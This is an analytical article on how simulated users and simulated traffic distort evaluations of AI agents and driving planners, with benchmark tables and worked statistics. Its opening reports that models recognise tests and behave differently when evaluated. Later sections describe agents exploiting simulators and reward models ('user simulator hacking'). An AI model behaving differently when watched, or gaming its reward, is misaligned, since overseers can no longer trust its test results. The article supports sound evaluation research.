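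*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's internal patterns linked to recognising tests. The model then cooperated more with misuse, but deception and self-preservation changed little. The researchers also suppressed patterns linked to monitoring and to faking good behaviour, so test recognition may not account for the whole effect.

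Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model often said that it was being tested, and the system card says of its behaviour there that "we do not trust it to be representative" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit conversations, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives little indication of how much, or in which direction, behaviour changed.

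These experiments all concern safety, so they don't show whether a customer-service agent works harder, or follows policy more strictly, when it recognises that the customer is simulated.

### Planners that exploit simulated traffic

A driving planner can do well in simulation for reasons that don't hold on the road, even without detecting that it is being tested. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) uses "planner overfitting" for behaviour that exploits errors in a model of the world. The paper isn't specific to driving, but a planner trained among simulated cars that always brake in time, as Intelligent Driver Model cars do, could similarly learn to force its way into small gaps.

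A driving planner that relies on simulated drivers to yield would make the same moves on a real road, and might be hit if the driver behind didn't brake. Testers could expose this habit by switching to simulated drivers who sometimes fail to yield. A language model that recognises a test might behave differently with a real customer, even if the customer wrote exactly what the simulated one had written. Switching to another simulated user might not expose this difference, because the model could recognise both as artificial.

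AI agents can also exploit simulated people without recognising that they are simulated. A sales agent trained on Chen's overly receptive customers might do this. A planner trained on both real and simulated traffic could come to behave as if it recognised the simulator. If the simulated cars moved a little too smoothly, it might learn to drive more boldly around smooth-moving cars.

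## How much does the score depend on which simulator is used?

Testers can measure this by rerunning the test on the same driving system or AI agent with different simulated people. If the score changes, the simulators can't all be accurate, but if it stays the same, they may all be accurate or share the same errors. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, the agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks varied by about nine points. Other swaps have changed scores more, and in driving they have changed which system scored best.

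### Learned traffic in place of IDM

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which controlled the surrounding cars in the nuPlan benchmark, with a diffusion model. A program ranks the surrounding vehicles by how much they interact with the test vehicle, based on distance, relative speed and heading. The diffusion model controls the highest-ranked vehicles, and the rest repeat their recorded movements. The planners drove through a random set of scenes and a hard set of unusual ones, and received scores from 0 to 100.

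| Planner | Random, IDM | Random, learned | Hard, IDM | Hard, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed human drive | 75.86 | 94.25 | 68.80 | 85.85 |
| PDM-Closed | 91.64 | 90.62 | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 91.29 | 90.48 | 76.07 | 67.44 |
| Diffusion-Planner | 83.21 | 88.46 | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| PlanTF | 78.86 | 84.98 | 60.34 | 73.41 |

PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that uses IDM to generate 15 candidate trajectories with different target speeds, simulates them and picks the best. Diffusion-Planner and PlanTF are neural networks trained to imitate human drivers. On the hard scenes, PDM-Closed led Diffusion-Planner by 6.4 points in IDM traffic but trailed it by 8.4 points in learned traffic. On the random scenes, it led by 8.4 points in IDM traffic and by 2.2 in learned traffic.

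Peng and colleagues conclude that learned traffic gives a fairer test than IDM traffic. The best evidence is that a replayed human drive, which repeats what a real driver did in the same scene, scores low in IDM traffic. It scores low because the replayed car can't react when IDM cars go where the real cars did not. In one junction scene, an IDM car follows the centre of its lane into the test vehicle's path, while the learned car adjusts its turn to avoid the test vehicle.

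*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) found the same penalty on another set of nuPlan scenes. The human drive scored 93.5 when the other cars replayed the log but 80.3 when they followed IDM, mainly because of collisions. Diffusion-Planner dropped from 89.6 to 82.7, while PDM-Closed barely changed, from 92.8 to 92.1. The paper's own planner, trained by reinforcement learning instead of imitation, also lost less than a point. IDM traffic therefore seems to penalise planners that drive like the people in the recordings, rather than learned planners in general.

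A high score for the human drive doesn't prove that the new traffic is realistic, though. The human drive would probably score highest under log replay, even though that method is flawed. In nuPlan-R, most vehicles may still be replaying the log, since only the highest-ranked ones react. This could raise the scores of planners that imitate the recorded driver, whether or not the reacting vehicles behave realistically.

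### Traffic that resembles the planner

The diffusion traffic might also favour Diffusion-Planner in particular, because both use a diffusion transformer. Diffusion-Planner predicts the surrounding vehicles' movements while it plans its own, and it may predict traffic from a similar network unusually well. Peng and colleagues also used Diffusion-Planner to drive the test vehicle when they checked the realism of their traffic.

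The other planners' scores suggest that a resemblance to recorded human driving explains the gains better than a shared architecture does. PlanTF doesn't use diffusion, but it gained 13.1 points on the hard scenes, almost twice Diffusion-Planner's 6.9. The replayed human drive, which contains no network, gained 17.1 points. The architecture could still account for a few of Diffusion-Planner's points.

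Traffic from another kind of learned model would help distinguish between the two explanations. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) also argue in *When Planners Meet Reality* that IDM traffic can hide planners' faults and bias rankings. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes a version of nuPlan with traffic from SMART, the token model, retrained on nuPlan's recordings. If Diffusion-Planner's advantage came from sharing an architecture with the traffic, that advantage should disappear with SMART traffic.

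There is direct evidence that a planner can benefit from traffic that drives like it does. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a planner by self-play, in which every car in the scene uses the same network. The planner, called PPO after its learning algorithm, had a near-zero rate of at-fault collisions among other PPO cars. Among IDM cars the rate was about ten times higher, and much more training did not steadily reduce it.

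On 1,000 highly interactive scenes, PPO scored 59.5 in traffic driven by PPO, 47.2 in SMART traffic, 45.1 in IDM traffic and 37.1 in replayed traffic. The resemblance between planner and traffic doesn't explain all of PPO's advantage in its own traffic, because PDM-Closed also scored higher in PPO traffic (29.2) than in IDM traffic (24.1). Resemblance doesn't always help, either, since a simple planner that follows IDM scored lower in IDM traffic (15.1) than in PPO traffic (20.6).

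Distelzweig and colleagues also trained a network whose driving style the tester can set to aggressive, normal or cautious. On 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, the better planner depended on the traffic:

| Surrounding traffic | PDM-Closed | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| IDM | 63.9 | 58.1 |
| PPO | 67.1 | 64.6 |
| SMART | 61.1 | 56.8 |
| Log replay | 56.9 | 53.4 |
| Aggressive | 55.4 | 58.0 |
| Normal | 53.6 | 55.3 |
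| Cautious | 47.7 | 52.3 |

PDM-Closed can't change lanes, so cautious drivers often block it. SMART traffic had the highest realism score of the models, 0.74. The other models scored 0.64 to 0.70, and the real logs scored 0.80. SMART's score is some reason to trust PDM-Closed's lead on these scenes, but it doesn't measure how the traffic responds to an unfamiliar planner.

### One agent, seven simulated users

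Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, ran a similar test for AI agents, using GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family and seven language models as the user. They also measured instruction fidelity, which is how well the simulated user followed its private instructions. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight rules based on those instructions, such as not inventing facts. Another model checked the rules, and Opus then graded each conversation. The user passed only if it kept every rule. With the average of 5.7 rules, a user that had an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping each one would pass only about 75 per cent of conversations.

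| Simulated user | Telecom | Airline | Retail | Banking | Mean success | User kept every rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 96.5% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 45.4% | 79.6% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.7% | 88.0% | 85.1% | 45.8% | 78.4% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 89.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 44.3% | 77.9% | 61.2% |
| Gemma-31B | 91.2% | 84.0% | 76.3% | 43.3% | 73.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemma-26B | 83.3% | 88.0% | 72.8% | 43.8% | 72.0% | 75.9% |
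| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.7% | 80.0% | 71.9% | 41.2% | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89.5% | 64.0% | 58.8% | 45.4% | 64.4% | 59.9% |

The agent's mean success rate ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 per cent across the seven simulators, a difference of 15.2 points. Excluding GPT-5.4-mini halves the range to 7.6 points. Each simulator attempted each task only once, so chance could produce a range of nearly six points even if the other six were equally helpful. The retail results are harder to attribute to chance. Even without GPT-5.4-mini, the agent's success rate was 85 to 89 per cent with three simulators and 72 to 76 per cent with the other three.

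The agent's success rate doesn't reliably show how well the simulated user followed its own instructions. The agent did almost as well with Qwen3.6-35B as the user as it did with Gemini-3.5-Flash, but Qwen broke a rule in far more conversations. Overall, the user broke at least one rule in 24.4 per cent of the episodes in which the agent succeeded.

Even conversations that passed could contain errors. In 54 of 658 telecom conversations, the simulated user did not take a required action on its mock phone, and the grader passed 23 of those 54 on every rule. In another successful conversation, Gemma-26B said it was turning off airplane mode but never called the tool to do so.

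### Why telling the agent too much hardly changes the score

The most common fault was premature disclosure, in which the simulated user gives information before the agent asks for it. In one telecom task, Qwen opened by giving its name and phone number, although it had been instructed to wait. Jain and Sandhu compared conversations with and without each type of fault within each combination of simulator and subject area. The agent's success rate was only 4.3 points lower on average when premature disclosure occurred, and in more than half of the combinations it was higher. Abandoning or changing the goal was much rarer, but the success rate was 51.5 points lower when it happened.

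The score changes so little because it depends on the outcome of the task, not on how the agent got the information. GPT-5.5 would nearly always have asked for the phone number, so getting it early seldom turns a failure into a success. But early disclosure does remove part of the task. In successful episodes with premature disclosure, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions on average. Jain and Sandhu say the disclosure caused this, but they don't report comparing the same tasks with and without it. Simulated users may disclose more in tasks that need fewer steps anyway.

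The choice of simulator could have a small average effect on one strong agent's score and still have a large effect on comparisons between agents. In an invented example, one agent remembers to ask for a necessary detail 99 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent. Once they have the detail, both complete the task 90 per cent of the time. With a simulated user who waits to be asked, they succeed 89 and 72 per cent of the time. With one who volunteers the detail, both succeed 90 per cent of the time. Changing the user raises the stronger agent's score by only one point but removes the 17-point difference between the agents.

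How much the user discloses also matters more when the agent might not realise that it needs to ask. On *AppWorld-UL*, a benchmark by Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), GPT-5.5 completed 78.1 per cent of tasks when it started with everything the user knew, and 12.8 per cent when the user refused to tell it anything. Under the normal rules it scored 41.8 per cent, on a stricter measure that also required it to have asked every necessary question. The missing detail may be which of several recently bought shirts the user wants to return, and an agent may pick one without noticing the others, whereas a phone company's agent routinely asks for a phone number.

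### Benchmarks that found little difference

Chen and colleagues also changed the model playing the user. The agent, GPT-5.5, scored 39.2 per cent with GPT-4.1 as the user, 44.5 per cent with GPT-5 and 41.8 per cent with GPT-5.5. Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026) did the same in *BizAgentBench*, using 50 long tasks based on the work of a payments company. Across four simulated users, an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B completed between 30.7 and 36.0 per cent of the tasks without breaking a business rule.

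Both teams conclude that their results depend little on the choice of simulator, and both restrict what the simulated user can do. In AppWorld-UL, the user has a fixed list of questions and answers. It decides whether the agent's question matches one on the list, and if so gives the answer in its own words. Otherwise it deflects, for example by telling the agent to decide for itself. Chen and colleagues judged only 4 of 312 replies to be wrong. In BizAgentBench, the user reveals facts when they become relevant, carries out one requested action at a time and then returns control to the agent. The user broke this procedure in 4 of the 50 tasks under an earlier prompt, and in none under a clearer one.

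The tighter roles probably explain part of the difference from UserProxyBench, where the users often ignored an instruction to withhold information. A fixed list of answers leaves a model fewer ways to go wrong. The scores are stable even though both benchmarks depend heavily on what the user says. In BizAgentBench, giving an agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash all the customer's information at the start raised its success rate from 43.3 to 70.0 per cent.

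There are other explanations too. In UserProxyBench's banking tasks, scores varied by only 4.6 points across the same seven loosely controlled users, so a score can be stable without a tightly restricted user. The choice of models also matters. All three users in AppWorld-UL were full-sized OpenAI models, and UserProxyBench would also have found a smaller range without GPT-5.4-mini. BizAgentBench has so few tasks that, even with three runs of each, it could easily miss a true difference of five points between two simulators. To isolate the effect of the role, researchers would need to run the same tasks with the same simulated users, once with a fixed list of answers and once with an ordinary written role.

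Restricting the simulated user's role makes a test easier to reproduce but doesn't make the user more realistic. Real customers volunteer irrelevant details, misremember things, and often have opinions about choices that AppWorld-UL's user would leave to the agent. Three simulated users that work from the same list of answers could produce nearly the same success rate, even if the rate with real customers would be different.

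### Users who are difficult on purpose

Some researchers deliberately make the simulated user harder to deal with. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built users who ask for services the agent can't provide, wander off the subject, get angry about failures and delays, or send very short or unfinished messages. A separate program tracks which facts the user has given and makes sure that the agent eventually gets them all. A failure therefore can't be blamed on missing information. Shim and colleagues tested five agents on 157 τ-bench tasks, with four runs of each:

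| Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable service | Off the subject | Impatient | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5% | 41.7% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.4% | 36.8% | 32.3% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.9% | 26.6% | 20.4% | 24.8% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.8% | 18.5% | 14.7% | 17.8% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 12.0% | 10.0% | 6.8% | 8.8% | 8.0% |

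Users who wandered off the subject reduced success the most, by an average of 29.1 per cent relative to cooperative users across these tasks and a set of travel and restaurant bookings. These users complain if the agent ignores their chatter, and an agent that keeps provoking complaints can run out of its 30 steps. Part of the drop therefore depends on that limit, though Shim and colleagues found 30 steps to be enough for most tasks. The five agents ranked in the same order with every type of user on both sets of tasks, but they differed widely in ability, so closely matched agents might not keep their order.

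The score also depends on how testers simulate a difficult user. On the booking tasks, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate was about 93 per cent with cooperative users. When Shim and colleagues told the simulator to wander off the subject and send incomplete messages, the rate was 87.6 per cent. When they used separate programs to produce the same two behaviours, it was 76.1 per cent. Human judges preferred the version with separate programs to the prompted one about 70 per cent of the time, but the comparison did not include real customers.

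*Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents RUT-Bench, which has seven versions of each of 234 tasks. One version has an ideal user, and the others have users who leave out details, give too much information, invent parameters, switch goals, contradict themselves or are hostile. GPT-5.4 completed 44.0 per cent of the tasks with ideal users but 24.8 per cent when the user left out details. The user's messages are written in advance, though, and the missing details are meant to be inferable from the conversation, so an agent may fail because it asks a question that a real user would gladly have answered.

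Yang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 label 1,000 conversations from WildChat, and 22.6 per cent fell into one of the six difficult categories. In RUT-Bench, six tasks out of seven have a difficult user. GPT-5.4's overall score of 37.3 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how it would do with a typical mix of users. Its average over the six difficult types is 36.3 per cent, so weighting the results by the share in WildChat gives

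$$0.774 \times 44.0 + 0.226 \times 36.3 \approx 42.3\ \text{per cent}$$

This calculation treats the six difficult types as equally common, but leaving out details was the most common in WildChat. If every difficult user left out details, the estimate would be 39.7 per cent, which is still above the published score. Even this estimate is rough, because people who chat with a general assistant may behave differently from people booking a hotel room or changing an order.

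Yang and colleagues' separate scores for each type of user are still useful because they show a developer which behaviour the system handles worst. The aggressive and cautious drivers in Distelzweig and colleagues' benchmark are similarly useful. PDM-Closed's low score in cautious traffic shows that the planner has a weakness, but not how much that weakness matters on real roads.

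## How does a simulator's error become a wrong reliability figure?

An agent's success rate is an average over the people it serves, so it depends on how common each kind of person is and how well the agent does with each. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, write out this average for a mix of tasks, and the same sum works for a mix of users. If a share $f_i$ of real users behave in way $i$, and the agent succeeds with a share $a_i$ of them, its true success rate is $S = \sum_i f_i a_i$. A simulator produces these kinds of behaviour in different shares $\hat f_i$, and the agent succeeds with the simulated versions at rates $\hat a_i$. The simulator bias is then

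$$\hat S - S = \underbrace{\sum_i (\hat f_i - f_i)\,a_i}_{\text{wrong mix}} + \underbrace{\sum_i \hat f_i\,(\hat a_i - a_i)}_{\text{wrong behaviour within a kind}}$$

Suppose 80 per cent of a shop's customers state their requests clearly (easy customers) and 20 per cent leave out details (hard customers). The agent succeeds with 95 per cent of easy customers and 50 per cent of hard ones, so its true success rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 86 per cent. If only 5 per cent of the simulated customers are hard, the measured success rate is 92.75 per cent, and the measured failure rate is 7.25 per cent, about half the true rate of 14 per cent. The bias of 6.75 percentage points is the error in the share of hard customers (15 points) multiplied by the gap in the agent's success between the two kinds (45 points). If the agent did equally well with both kinds, the error in the mix would not bias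 its score.

Suppose also that the simulated hard customers are milder than real ones, and that the agent succeeds with 70 per cent of these simulated customers. A tester who knows the real mix of customers can reweight the results to match, which gives 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 90 per cent. That is still four percentage points too high, because reweighting doesn't correct how the simulated customers behave.

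Running more conversations doesn't help either. With 10,000 simulated conversations at the 95/5 mix, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 92.2 to 93.3 per cent, well above the true 86. Milletarì and Kundu make the same point about tasks, and warn against counting repeated runs as new tasks. In their example with 20 artificial tasks, each run 20 times, treating all 400 runs as separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, when the correct figure was 7.3.

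The sum also helps show which simulator faults matter most. In the 2,618 conversations that Jain and Sandhu graded, the simulated user gave information too early 480 times and abandoned or changed its goal 134 times. Success was 4.3 points lower when the user disclosed information early and 51.5 points lower when its goal changed. If each fault occurred in a different conversation, these drops take about 0.8 and 2.6 points off the overall rate, respectively. Goal changes therefore probably lowered the score three times as much as early disclosure, although they were less frequent.

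A simulated user's faults can account for most of the failures in a test. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) compares two ways of running the simulated user. Of 500 workflows, 137 failed with one method and 34 with the other. The assistant chose the right tool 99.98 per cent of the time, so blaming it for the failures would have been almost entirely wrong. In half of its faults, the weaker simulator lost track of the goal, for example by skipping a step or doing tasks out of order.

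Simulator faults can also raise the score. Zheng and colleagues count a false positive when a task passes even though the simulated user broke its role, for instance by taking a shortcut to the right final state. The false-positive rate reached 64.7 per cent with one combination of simulator and language model.

### Behaviour that never appears

To reweight, a tester multiplies the results for each kind of user by $f_i/\hat f_i$. This fails if the simulator never produces one kind, because $\hat f_i$ is zero and there are no results to multiply. In the shop example, a simulator with only easy customers would give a success rate of 95 per cent. If the tester knew that 20 per cent of real customers were hard, they would still know only that the true rate was between 76 per cent, if the agent failed with every hard customer, and 96 per cent, if it succeeded with every one. The range is always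 as wide as the missing kind's share of real users, which the tester can learn only from real people.

*Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) argues that driving simulators have gaps of this kind. Driver models miss part of the range of human error, even when testers vary them at random. Simulators also usually vary physical conditions independently, so dangerous combinations, such as a slippery road, poor visibility and late braking, occur too rarely.

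Suppose each of those three conditions occurs in 1 per cent of drives. If they are independent, all three coincide once in a million drives. But bad weather causes both slippery roads and poor visibility. If visibility is poor on half of the slippery drives, all three coincide once in 20,000 drives, 50 times as often. A tester who checked only how often each condition occurred by itself would find nothing wrong with the simulator.

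### Eight successes in a row

A small error in the success rate becomes much larger when the test measures consistency. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k (read "pass hat k") in τ-bench. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If the agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ trials of a task, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

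Pass^$k$ is the share of possible groups of $k$ trials that contain only successes. With six successes in eight trials, for example, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 54 per cent. Squaring the observed success rate of 75 per cent would give 56 per cent, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates pass^$k$ on average.

Testers also have to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25 per cent. If its chance of success were 61 per cent on every task, pass^8 would be 0.61⁸, or about 2 per cent. The agent must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

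Now suppose that the agent is perfect but the simulated user ruins 5 per cent of episodes, spread evenly over the tasks. A single attempt succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and pass^8 can't exceed

$$0.95^8 \approx 66\ \text{per cent}$$

If the same 5 per cent of episodes all came from a few tasks that the simulator always made impossible, pass^8 would be 95 per cent. The effect on pass^8 therefore depends on how the errors are distributed across tasks as well as how common they are. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated user's errors made the task impossible in 12 per cent of retail conversations. If those errors were spread evenly across tasks, a perfect agent's pass^8 would be at most 36 per cent.

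A high pass^8 can also mislead, because τ-bench repeats each task with the same written role. Only the random choice of words differs between trials. To see what this leaves out, take the agent that succeeds with 95 per cent of easy customers and 50 per cent of hard ones, in the real 80/20 mix. If the test picks one customer and repeats the conversation eight times, the chance of eight successes is

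$$0.8 \times 0.95^8 + 0.2 \times 0.50^8 \approx 53\ \text{per cent}$$

If it draws a new customer each time, every attempt has an 86 per cent chance of success, and the chance of eight in a row is

$$0.86^8 \approx 30\ \text{per cent}$$

For a regular customer, the higher figure is the chance that the agent gets the same kind of request right eight times. A shop that wants to know whether its next eight customers will all be served correctly needs the lower one. Even that figure assumes the outcomes are independent, as *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) does for pass^k. If the shop's stock system sometimes broke down for everybody at once, failures would cluster, and runs of eight successes would be more common for the same average success rate.

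*AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on a framework for testing agents, confuses the two figures. An agent in the paper succeeds in eight of ten trials of a task, which gives a pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2 per cent. *AgentWorld* interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But the trials repeat one task, and ten are too few to estimate pass^8 well. Ten trials can only give estimates of 0, 2.2, 20 or 100 per cent, whereas an agent with a true success rate of 80 per cent would have a true pass^8 of 17 per cent.

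### When a ranking survives

A developer who only wants to pick the better of two agents can tolerate some bias. If $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the simulator's biases for agents A and B, then

$$\hat S_A - \hat S_B = (S_A - S_B) + (b_A - b_B)$$

If the simulator's bias is the same for both agents, it cancels out and the ranking is correct. The ranking is also correct if the simulator ruins the same share of every agent's episodes, although the gap between the agents shrinks. The ranking reverses if the bias favors the worse agent by more than the better agent's true lead.

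The agent in the shop example, now called A, does very well with easy customers and badly with hard ones. Agent B is slightly worse with easy customers but much better with hard ones:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success with easy customers | 95% | 90% |
| Success with hard customers | 50% | 80% |
| Success with the real mix (20% hard) | 86% | 88% |
| Success with the simulated mix (5% hard) | 92.75% | 89.5% |
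| Pass^8, real mix, same customer repeated | 53% | 38% |
| Pass^8, real mix, new customer each time | 30% | 36% |

B is better with real customers, but the simulator ranks A first. The two agents perform equally well when one customer in seven (about 14 per cent) is hard, so a developer choosing between them only needs to know whether the real share is above or below that. If one agent were better with both kinds of customer, an error in the mix could not reverse the ranking, though unrealistic behaviour within either kind still could. Rankings of driving planners reversed in this way when learned traffic models replaced the Intelligent Driver Model.

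The wrong agent can score higher on pass^8 even when the mix of customers is right. A leads by 15 points when the same customer is repeated, because it is consistent with easy customers, but B leads by six points when each trial has a new customer.

### Rare crashes

In driving, the sum runs over traffic situations instead of kinds of user, and the situations that cause crashes are so rare that a tester may simulate millions of drives without seeing one. Importance sampling makes them more common in the test and corrects for this afterwards. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of a sequence of traffic movements $x$ under the traffic model, and $q(x)$ its probability in the altered test. The tester runs $n$ drives in the altered traffic and estimates the crash rate as

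$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf 1[\text{crash}_j]\;\frac{P(x_j)}{q(x_j)}$$

where $\mathbf 1[\text{crash}_j]$ is 1 if drive $j$ ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio $P/q$ makes each crash count for less if the test made it more likely. The average result is the same as under the unaltered traffic model, provided that $q(x)$ is above zero for every sequence that could cause a crash.

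The ratio is a product over all the movements in a drive, so it can vary enormously between drives. If the test doubled or halved the probability of each of ten movements, the ratio could range from about 0.001 to 1,000, and a few drives would dominate the estimate. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* warns that this can make importance sampling very inefficient in complex scenes. Feng, Yan and colleagues reduced the problem in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021) by altering a few movements and leaving the rest of the traffic unchanged.

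*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained a neural network to decide when to make those alterations. At each moment, the network sets the probability that the most dangerously placed vehicle makes an aggressive move, while all the others follow the traffic model. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles because nearly every moment of driving is uneventful and provides nothing to learn from, so the paper's "dense" method trains only on the critical moments. In a simpler task, where the network only had to cause crashes, the dense method discarded 99.3 per cent of the time steps and learned the task, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning failed.

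On a simulated two-lane motorway, estimating the crash rate to within 30 per cent took about 190 million short drives in the unaltered traffic and about 91,000 in the altered traffic, some 2,100 times fewer. The raw crash rate was 1.58 per ten million drives in the unaltered traffic and 3.21 per thousand in the altered traffic, but the two rates agreed after weighting. The team also put a real Lincoln car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, where the estimates took 156 and 117 drives.

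The motorway comparison is less precise than the number of drives suggests. The unaltered traffic simulation ran for 234 million drives, but at that crash rate it would have produced only about 37 crashes, so the comparison could have missed an error of 20 or 30 per cent in the faster method. A more important limit is that the study defines "unbiased" as having the same average result as the unaltered simulation. The study argues that this simulation represents real-world safety because it is built entirely from recorded driving, but that is true only if the model also gets the frequency of dangerous manoeuvres right.

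For example, suppose that in the traffic model another car cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 drives, and the vehicle under test crashes in 1 per cent of such cases. The true crash rate within the model is one in a million. A tester makes the cut-in happen in half of 1,000 drives and sees five crashes. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

$$\frac{5 \times 0.0002}{1{,}000} = 1\ \text{in a million}$$

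This estimate is exactly right for the model. But if real drivers cut in three times in 10,000 drives, the real crash rate is three in a million, and running more simulated drives will make the estimate more precise without correcting it. If a crash required two such manoeuvres, each independently three times as common in reality as in the model, the estimate would be too low by a factor of nine. If the model gives a manoeuvre a probability of zero, any crash it causes has a weight of zero, even when the tester stages the manoeuvre deliberately.

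An error of this size can easily arise from limited data. A developer who has recorded only four dangerous cut-ins can't rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a true rate about two and a half times the recorded one. *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing* (Huang, Arief and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much such uncertainty affects the estimated crash rate. The tester draws many new datasets at random from the original recordings and fits the traffic model to each. The tester then reweights the existing simulation results to match each new model, without rerunning the simulations, and sees how much the estimate varies. This reveals the error from having too few recordings, but not the error from unrepresentative recordings, such as those that predate automated cars.

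### Training against the error

Developers also use simulated people to train agents, and training makes an otherwise fixed bias grow, because the agent learns whatever raises its score. Suppose a change to the shop's agent raises its success rate by one percentage point with easy customers and lowers it by ten points with hard ones. With the simulated mix, where 5 per cent of customers are hard, overall success rises by 0.45 points, so training favours the change. With the real mix, where 20 per cent are hard, overall success falls by 1.2 points.

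A fault that hardly affects a test score can matter more in training. An agent trained with simulated users who give information too early could learn to stop asking for it, though Jain and Sandhu didn't train any agents to test this.

In *LOGIGEN* (2026), researchers trained customer-service agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the user at two temperature settings, which control how random a model's wording is. The agent trained with the more predictable user earned higher rewards. Its retail score stayed high with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, but with GPT-4.1 it peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The training reward did not reflect this decline. The agent trained with the more varied user earned lower rewards but eventually scored higher with GPT-4.1 as the user. The researchers call this "user simulator hacking" and suggest that the first agent learned phrasings that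 drew extra hints from DeepSeek. They give no examples, and the agent may simply have become too used to one style of conversation.

GPT-4.1 is also a simulated user, so its scores can't show how the agents would do with people. The same is true of the results in *MIMESIS*, where agents trained with a more humanlike simulator did better with all nine unfamiliar user models. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, did test assistants with people. They trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person, and another was the same model further trained on real users' messages from WildChat. Language models scored the conversations out of 100, and 283 people compared the assistants while writing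 a blog post, a story or a personal statement.

| Assistant | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the WildChat-trained user | How often people preferred it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the WildChat-trained user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points, but people showed no clear preference for the trained assistant over the original. They preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat-trained user to the original, and chose it over the other trained assistant 57.3 per cent of the time. A developer who tested only with the role-playing user would have missed this difference, because the two trained assistants scored almost the same with that user.

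The assistant trained with the role-playing user probably learned to exploit more than that simulated user. It also gained 12 points with the WildChat-trained user, which wasn't part of its training, but people still didn't prefer it. The same language models scored these conversations and supplied the training rewards, so some of the gain may have come from learning to produce responses that those models score highly.

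## Can simulated users be made more faithful, and would the metrics show it?

In Suh and colleagues' study, people preferred the assistant whose simulated user had learned from real WildChat messages. Other teams have also tried to make simulated users more faithful by retraining the model that plays the user or changing its instructions. Most of these methods make the simulated user sound more like a person. It is harder to tell whether they make an agent's measured success rate more accurate, because few teams have checked their simulators against people and the usual realism scores can miss serious faults.

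### Training on the user's half of the conversation

Developers train chatbots to give complete, polite and well-organised answers, and these habits persist when a chatbot plays the user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) built UserLM to avoid this. They had GPT-4o summarise the user's goal in each of 343,951 WildChat conversations, then trained a model to predict every user message from the goal and the conversation so far. The model also learned to write a marker when the real user had left. UserLM did better when its training started from a base model, which has learned only to continue text, than from a model already trained as an assistant.

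| | People | UserLM | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording in opening messages (0–100) | 94.0 | 94.6 | 74.4 |
| AI-text detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 90% | 80% | 3% |
| Stayed in the user's role when the assistant asked it for the answer | – | 94% | 39% |
| Ended the conversation at the right point (0–100) | – | 64 | 1 |

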